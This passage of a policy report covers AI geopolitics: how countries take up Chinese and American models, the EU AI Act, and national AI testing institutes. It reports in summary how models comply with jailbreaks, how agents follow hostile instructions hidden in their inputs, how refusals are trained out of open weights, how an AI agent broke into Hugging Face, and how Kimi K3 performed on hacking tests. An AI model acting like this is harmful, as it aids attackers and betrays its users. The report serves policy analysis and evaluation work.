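African developers seem to choose models mainly for practical reasons. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3, then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. It could also handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing what China offers, and that they might choose differently if American companies offered competitive products.

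Munga cites a count of more than 150,000 models that developers have adapted from China's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 from Google's. The count includes work from every continent, and many of the adapted models probably have few users.

Governments mix suppliers too. Semafor, an American news site, interviewed officials at a United Nations AI conference in Geneva in July, and the Associated Press looked at several more countries in October in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Together with Munga's study, they give this picture:

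| Country | Chinese part | American part |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Qwen 3, the base of Sunflower | Google's Gemma, for newer work |
| Tanzania | National fibre network; Chinese models as an option for start-ups | American models as the other option |
| Cameroon | State grants and loans for projects that use or support AI | IBM mainframe that runs a model for civil servants |
| Singapore | Chinese models as a base for local ones | A new Anthropic office |
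| Saudi Arabia | Open model beneath a platform from the state-backed company Humain | Nvidia chips |

Chinese money has had little influence on the choice of AI model in Cameroon and Tanzania. The research laboratory AidData has found AI-related projects with Chinese state finance in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, and Cameroon is among the largest recipients. Yet the head of Cameroon's IT agency told Semafor that the country's small model for civil servants, trained on government data, does not run on a Chinese-built system. Chinese companies built Tanzania's fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs the country's ICT Commission, said that "America leads the pack" in AI and that China was catching up. He is developing a national model that start-ups can build on with American or Chinese technology.

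Singapore and Saudi Arabia can afford American products and still use Chinese models. The Saudi oil company Aramco seems fairly relaxed about them, according to Semafor, and so does Singapore. Richer customers may worry less because they have the engineers to test and adapt the models they download. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan, a close American ally, to accept cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

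Other officials in Geneva were wary. They disliked that Chinese developers had not disclosed their training data, and they feared replacing dependence on one great power with dependence on another. The extent of their caution is hard to measure, since the evidence comes from one reporter's conversations at one event. Pew Research Center surveys suggest that people in middle-income countries are coming to trust China more on AI.

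Poorer countries also have new options beyond the United States and China. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts India and the Gulf states among the suppliers providing them and sees this as a challenge to American leadership.

### Pax Silica and the American export programme

The US government's main counter-offer has two parts. The first is Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure, implicitly aimed at China. The second is an export programme meant to sell foreign countries a complete set of American AI technology and help them pay for and use it.

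India joined the Pax Silica coalition at its AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The commentator Ratna writes in *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy* that the declaration covers critical minerals, chip manufacturing, energy and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, presented the coalition as an answer to "weaponized dependency". Kratsios introduced the export programme at the same summit. He argued that leadership would depend partly on whose systems became the default, which is close to Ding's argument about diffusion. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and Semafor counts dozens of members.

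Signed agreements are much easier to find than deliveries. The largest projects in member countries are commercial deals, such as Kazakhstan's agreement worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley". American diplomacy may have helped bring about such deals, but Nvidia would probably want to sell chips in a country with cheap electricity anyway.

American export controls also make the American offer less attractive. The November rule that requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempts American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes sense as a way to stop chips from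 reaching China, but a government that wants its own computing power will notice that the rule favours American data-centre owners, and free Chinese weights will look better to it.

### What adoption gives Beijing

Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that China was committed to open-source models, and offered AI as an "international public good", according to *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* (Lim and Wen, 2026). He also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". This message is attractive to countries that cannot build their own models, especially after the June order, and it supports China's new international AI organisation.

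The companies have their own reasons for publishing weights. The technology analyst Poe Zhao describes open weights as a "distribution strategy" in The Indian Express' *What Chinese AI model Kimi's success says about the next phase*. American laboratories already have cloud platforms and business customers around the world, while Chinese ones need another way to reach developers. Chinese laboratories are also short of chips, and publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computing power. By late July, seven providers were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter. The United States could compete in open models, since its companies make stronger models but mostly choose to keep them closed. Google's success in Uganda suggests that African developers would use more American open models if they were good and cheap.

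Beijing gets much less control from a downloaded model than from a telecoms network. A Chinese company that runs a network can read its traffic or raise its maintenance fees. Once a ministry has copied a model onto its own machines, the Chinese developer cannot see the questions, change the answers or withdraw the copy. The Ugandan developer moved from a Chinese base model to an American one without asking anyone. The State Department told Semafor that Chinese partnerships tend to end in dependence on Chinese infrastructure and standards. That worry is reasonable for data centres and cloud services, but less so for models that people run themselves.

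A model could still influence people through its answers. Testers found that Chinese views on Taiwan's chip industry could appear in the answers of a research assistant built on DeepSeek, according to Semafor. An economics ministry could adopt such a bias without noticing. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but the finding fits what independent users have seen. In April, Kratsios warned that distillation can remove the safeguards meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

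Downloaded models lack some of this censorship, because a Chinese chatbot's refusals may come from a filter that the company runs separately from the model's weights. The China analyst Samm Sacks notes that some Chinese models used abroad answer questions that might be blocked in China. Bias learned in training stays in the weights, but users can train the model further to reduce it. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and published the result. Users cannot do this with closed American models, which may have biases of their own.

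Retraining works best on problems that people know about. Perplexity could correct refusals about Tiananmen Square because anyone can test for them by asking. A slight bias in advice on mining contracts would be much harder to find, especially for a small agency that does not know what the model was trained on. So the influence is probably real but weak, and Beijing cannot adjust it after a model is downloaded. Beijing gains more from goodwill and from having more developers who know Chinese models well and may consider the next Chinese model first.

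### Safety rules after the weights are public

Anthropic was able to add a new classifier for every Fable 5 user in June because it ran the model on its own servers. Nobody can do this for K3. Moonshot can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. They can run it without any classifier and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The Chinese government can punish Moonshot or forbid the next release, but it has no more power than Washington over a copy in Lagos or São Paulo. It therefore has to decide whether to allow a model before the weights are published. Ball wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed companies to publish models this good. Beijing may hesitate to ban them even if it becomes worried about misuse, because a ban would be embarrassing after Xi's promise of open models, and Chinese laboratories rely on open weights to win users.

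Governments keep some control over open-weight models. Few people can afford to run a model of K3's size, so most users reach it through hosting companies, which governments can locate and fine. A government could require those companies to filter requests or report misuse. Placing Moonshot on the Entity List would deter many American businesses. But these measures become less effective as models get smaller and hardware gets cheaper, and they would not affect a well-funded criminal group that runs its own servers.

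K3's weakness in hacking limits the danger for now, but that may not last long. If Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by seven or eight months in general ability, a model comparable to Fable 5 could be freely available in the first months of 2027, though matching its hacking ability may take longer. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four allies, warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Developing countries often have weak cyber defences, so such a model could harm them badly, even though they have the most to gain from free weights.

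No developer can recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Google, for example, cannot recall Gemma. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing has more say than Washington over which models become impossible to recall.

### Bargaining between two powers

A country that can get AI from either the United States or China should be able to demand better terms from both. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, proposes that middle powers such as India, France and Japan threaten to switch to open-weight models whenever Washington restricts chips or access. The threat is meant to make both powers offer more technology with fewer conditions. The article argues that these countries should act as a group because a single country is too easy to bully.

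The logic is simple to write down. Suppose a government values an American package at U, its conditions cost the government c, and its best alternative is worth V. It should accept if U − c is at least V, so the most that Washington can demand is

c = U − V

If an American package is worth 10 to a government and its alternative is worth 2, Washington can impose conditions that reduce the package's value by up to 8. If free Chinese models raise the value of the alternative to 5, that limit falls to 5. This applies only to things China can supply. Free weights improve the alternative a lot when the American offer is access to a chatbot, but hardly at all when it is 100,000 Nvidia chips.

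*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "technological swing states" for countries with both technical ability and room for manoeuvre, and takes South Korea, Singapore and India as its cases. These countries can delay commitments, align with different powers on different issues, or act as go-betweens on rules. The go-between role depends on AI models being hard to understand. Because neither great power can fully check the other's systems or promises, a trusted third country could gain influence by certifying and auditing them. Most developing countries lack the expertise to do this.

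Kazakhstan is a good test of whether a country can avoid choosing sides, because it has openly tried to join both. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and three weeks later attended a signing ceremony in Shanghai that made Kazakhstan a founding member of China's AI organisation. The country also has the Nvidia deal, and Chinese direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. In October it still belonged to both groups.

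It is unclear whether Kazakhstan gained anything by bargaining. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, which the United States and China would want even if Chinese models were not free. Washington has not visibly softened its terms. The State Department said that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while substantially participating in initiatives with a competing vision. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, says the country is in a "very precarious spot". If the State Department enforces its statement, Kazakhstan will have to choose which membership to give up.

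Singapore's experience also counts against the theory. It uses Chinese models, hosts American companies and has considered joining China's organisation, but this flexibility did not exempt it from the November licence rule, which responds to the diversion of chips to China. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reaches a more modest conclusion from India and the United Arab Emirates, that most countries cannot become fully independent but need not rely wholly on one power. Open weights make it easier to avoid relying on one power for models. Kazakhstan's data centre valley, however, will need chips that Washington can refuse to license, whichever country's models it runs.

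## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

Kazakhstan and Singapore can bargain over whose AI they use, but they have little say in how companies build it. The European Union wants a say, although it has few frontier developers of its own. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets duties for any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The EU relies on access to its market to make these companies comply.

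### Duties for every model and extra duties for the largest

The Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. Developers must comply even if they have no office in the EU. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act also covers models based elsewhere if people use their outputs in the EU.

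According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose AI model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 of these a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would pass the threshold in about twelve days. Frontier developers will pass it easily. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission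 can designate other models as posing systemic risk.

Developers of these models must test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in a few general sentences, so independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

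Under that chapter, a company writes a Safety and Security Model Report. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists its contents: how the company evaluated the model, the conditions under which testers attacked it, how the company assessed systemic risks and how it reports incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two stronger elements of the Code: human uplift tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon, and a commitment by companies not to proceed in some circumstances where they could lose control of a model. But companies do much of the testing themselves, and the rules do not require an outside evaluator in every case.

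Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, having objected that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese laboratory was on the Commission's first list of signatories that August.

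Meta refused to sign the Code, so it does not have to follow the Code's details, but it must still comply with the Act. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. That would require formal European standards, which nobody has yet written for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone.

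### The timetable and the first requests

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, just six days before much of the original Act was due to apply. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
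| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; labels for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants (previously August 2026) |
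| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models before release. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million.

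The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about security, independent testing and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of this set, though Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the Office. So many companies had done neither a year after the duty to publish began, which suggests that the rules had little effect on smaller developers before the Office could enforce them.

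These requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission had apparently not fined any model developer under the Act by early December. Some Europeans wanted it to move faster. After an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the incident with "silence". Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

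### American pressure and European doubts

The Trump administration objects to European digital regulation in general, but its strongest complaints have been about laws other than the AI rules. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. On 24 July he promised a Section 301 investigation, the procedure the United States used to impose tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier linked tariff relief to looser digital rules.

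The case that Europeans softened the AI Act for their own reasons is fairly strong. In July 2025, the heads of European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for lighter rules, but the Commission refused to change the timetable, RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) reports. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, then called for a pause on the rules for high-risk AI systems. By November the Commission had changed its mind and proposed delaying key deadlines. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the proposal to complaints from industry and member states, and to the lack of technical standards that companies needed to show compliance.

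The EU's choice of which rules to postpone is even better evidence. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which affect banks, manufacturers and employers across Europe, by 12 to 16 months. It did not change the enforcement date for the duties on general-purpose models, which apply mostly to American companies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a developer builds on its own model, and lowered the caps on penalties for firms with fewer than 750 staff and modest turnover. If Washington had dictated the changes, the relief would probably have gone to different companies.

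American influence could still have worked less directly, through competition rather than threats. *The Washington Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes European leaders who feared falling behind a lightly regulated United States. American companies also sell high-risk systems and benefit from the delay. World Commerce Review concludes that public sources cannot show how much American pressure mattered. That pressure may matter more in enforcement, because an investigation that the Commission decides not to open leaves no public record. The AI Office did send its first requests a month after Trump's threat, but sending requests takes little effort.

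### The Brussels effect

Supporters of the Act hoped its influence would spread well beyond Europe through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Bradford (2012) argues in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can export its rules without help from international institutions or other governments. If a foreign company finds it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to run two versions of its business, it has a reason to want its competitors at home to face the same rules, and other governments may copy those rules.

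The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Once companies had rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data to comply with it, they had little reason to keep a weaker system for people outside the EU.

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable, and the rules must be strict. The people or products it regulates must be unable to escape its rules by moving, and companies must find it hard to divide their business between markets.

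Europe's market is large and rich enough to matter to any AI company, although some will leave. OpenEvidence, an American medical AI service, withdrew from the EU and Britain citing regulatory risk, according to the FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere*. OpenEvidence is not a frontier developer, so its exit shows little about what OpenAI or Google would do. The AI Office's capacity is harder to judge. It has a panel of 60 independent experts and is recruiting, but the companies it must check have far more specialists and computing power.

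The EU's rules are stricter than any American federal law on AI. The difference from state law is smaller, because California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

The Act applies to models sold or used in the EU, so a company cannot escape it by moving its head office. It is harder to enforce when a model's weights are open. If a Chinese laboratory released its weights and ignored the Act, the AI Office could keep its paid service out of Europe, but Europeans could probably still get the weights.

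### Whether a company can split a frontier model

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth condition. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that AI compliance is much easier to divide by market than data protection. A company can train one model, sell it everywhere, and give the full documentation only to European customers and regulators. Training is the expensive part, so a second set of paperwork costs little. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model for each market would be too expensive.

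Both are partly right, because the duties differ. A company cannot protect a model's weights only in Europe, since a copy stolen in Texas is just as dangerous. It also makes no sense to test whether a model can help make bioweapons and then use the results only in Europe. Anyone, anywhere, can read a published training summary. But a company can easily limit incident reports, content labels and filters like Anthropic's June classifier to Europe. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for duties that concern catastrophic risks and weakest for those that users notice.

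Developers can also delay a European release. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after most of the world in 2023, and in 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models barred European companies from using the versions that handle images. Those cases had more to do with privacy law than with the AI Act. A delay is attractive to developers when a rule is slow or its meaning is uncertain, but it sets European users back considerably. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR measured in November, a three-month delay would leave Europeans with models that handle tasks a little over half as long as the newest ones can.

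The evidence so far is limited. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies around the world still used the GDPR's vocabulary, but that only Mistral's explicitly mentioned the AI Act. However, privacy policies reveal little about safety testing, and the study came out before enforcement began. It is also hard to tell how much the EU has changed companies' behaviour, because several signatories had safety frameworks before the Code. The EU has at least made it harder for them to drop those frameworks without explanation.

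### Which governments have followed

Governments have copied the Act much less than the privacy law. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They searched for requirements to assess large-scale risks, test models and report serious incidents, and for bans on certain uses. Of the 382 provisions they found, only 85 were binding and in force, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those 85.

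| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | What applies to model developers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more above 10^25 operations |
| Brazil | 18 | Nothing yet; the rules cover courts, elections and crime, and a general AI bill is in committee |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Nothing binding; the rules are in two laws on online safety and crime |
| South Korea | 8 | Risk-management duties, with a threshold of 10^26 operations |
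| Japan | 0 | Government guidance |
| Chile, Kenya and Nigeria | 0 | Bills with mandatory duties, none passed |

South Korea has come closest to following the EU, but its extra duties apply only to models that are state of the art, pose a severe risk and exceed a compute threshold ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the extra duties in the EU but not in Korea. The study is inconsistent on whether Korea also requires developers to test their models. Its abstract says no such binding duty exists outside the EU, but its chapter on testing lists one in Korean law.

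Chile's experience shows why copying the Act is difficult. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that the government's AI bill was unlikely to advance, and one of them said it was closely modelled on the EU's law. Academics, companies and campaigners had opposed the bill, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Most countries that borrow from the Act adopt its approach to high-risk uses and leave out its rules for models. This is understandable, since a government can enforce rules on a hospital or bank in its own territory much more easily than on a laboratory in San Francisco.

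The count favors the EU because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act. Legal form can also mislead. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with a more modest theory, in which the Act is one experiment among several and governments learn from each other. The twenty jurisdictions fit the second theory better.

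### The argument that such rules have little hold

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the EU or any similar power can shape frontier development from outside. He thinks the Code's safety chapter is an effective tool, but that the EU could not enforce anything truly burdensome, because a developer could use its own economic weight and call on the American government for help. He argues that market-based regulation works best when few politicians are paying attention, which helped the GDPR but is no longer possible for AI. He is also unsure how much the EU's transparency rules add to California's. He would rather these countries focused on protecting themselves from misuse and economic disruption.

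Leicht cited repeated delays, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on time, and the largest American developers except Meta signed up to at least the safety chapter. His main prediction is still untested, since the AI Office has not publicly ordered a leading developer to do anything expensive. Schwab and colleagues add that most of the twenty jurisdictions already regulate how people use AI, which is roughly what he recommends.

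Europe's lack of frontier developers weakens its position most in a serious dispute. The Commission's strongest sanction is to take a model off the market, which would also cut off the European companies that rely on it, much as the American order did in June. The threat would be more credible if there were a good European substitute. Fines would not cut off these companies, but they invite American tariffs. The EU could write rules that American companies follow without technological strength of its own, though it may need some to enforce a rule they are determined to resist.

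## Who tests AI models and writes technical standards

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but leaves much of the checking to them. A rule like this has little effect until someone builds a test, runs it and persuades others to accept the result. Companies, government institutes and standards bodies share this work. A government that does it well can influence what counts as safe, even in countries where it has no authority.

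### Turning a rule into a score

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent set of 600 chemistry questions that the American company Scale AI worked on with the US government's testing centre. Each question could come from an honest chemist or from someone planning harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, while the best got about two-thirds. The models often recognised that a question was risky and answered it anyway.

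Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But this means other governments have to trust Scale's questions and marking, even though Scale also sells training data to AI developers. The score also doesn't determine how much help is too much, so a regulator would still have to choose a limit and defend it.

### Britain's institute and the international network

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in early 2025. UK AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe. It tests leading models, often before release, but only with the companies' permission. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according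 to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The United States and several other countries soon set up institutes of their own. In November 2024, ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's stated aim was to align its members' research, testing and guidance.

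In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network writes advice on how to test AI models. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. They have not agreed on how much to publish when the details could help an attacker.

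In July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed their first guide to best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings comparable and "elicitation", which means trying to draw out a model's best performance. Careless elicitation can make a capable model look weak. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt supplied by its developer.

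The guide is not binding, but it can save governments work, because an institute in Kenya or Singapore could rely on a British test result if it knew how the British ran the test.

### How the American institute became CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute began work in 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Late that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation.

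The Trump administration planned to rename the AI Safety Institute. An early draft of the announcement, from the end of May 2025, kept "safety" in the name and left the body's responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

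The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued to test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its published tasks also included assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries, guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also about 12 times as likely as those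 built on the American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working with. Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates".

A biased choice of questions could not easily explain a gap of 94 to 8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reported a strength in a Chinese model, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. But the instruction to publish covers only Chinese models, so the centre's published comparisons reveal much more about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about OpenAI's.

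The centre changed its name again in 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks in almost the same words as in 2025.

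ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute. One director lasted a few days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

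The centre has also stopped publishing assessments of models, and the newest one in NIST's list of announcements is from July. It still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring how much a model adds to what a person can already do. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but not released it.

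Some people told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Britain made a similar move in July, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham put UK AISI under a taskforce that reports to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Unlike the American centre, the British institute is still publishing, and foreign governments can hardly rely on American results they never see.

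A House committee voted in June to advance a bill that would put the American centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The law would at least make the centre harder to rename or abolish.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The latest published American assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint one with the British. It appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it published the weights. CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers but could not yet do that with K3, and the way K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests of hacking ability.

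They reported results from two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table also includes two percentages, given to one decimal place, from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, along with the American average.

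| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking but still far behind the leading American models. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is weak evidence of K3's ability, since it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average step reached is better evidence because every attempt counts towards it.

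The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had tested the American models with company-run filters switched off to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get the filtered versions. For a criminal choosing a tool, the gap is therefore smaller than 76 to 32, and K3 may even be more useful.

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

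Scores also vary with testing arrangements. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 about 21 per cent on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, three points lower than in the joint report.

UK AISI has estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, perform as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI also finds that DeepSeek trails, but estimates a somewhat longer lag of eight months in general ability.

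Open weights make this kind of outside testing easier than it is for American models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it for months without asking Z.ai, while a tester who wants Claude or GPT without its filters needs help from Anthropic or OpenAI. But the institutes could not see Moonshot's training data or make the company fix the safeguards or delay the release, and it published the weights on the day it had planned.

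They could not have forced an American company to do these things either. Anthropic added its new classifier in June while under an order from the Commerce Department, which has legal powers that its testing centre lacks. No American or British government department has such powers over Moonshot. The Chinese government does, but the tests it already requires for Chinese models mostly cover other things.

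### How ISO and IEC decide

An institute's test has more influence if it becomes part of an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute became its secretariat. Their standards are voluntary, but members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Regulators and large customers also often cite them.

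A national body that wants a new standard submits a proposal. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the committee members who vote approve it and, in a large committee, at least five of them promise to take an active part. Their experts then draft the text, and national bodies comment on successive versions.

The final draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Each country has one vote. If 30 committee members vote and nobody else does, eight objections defeat the draft.

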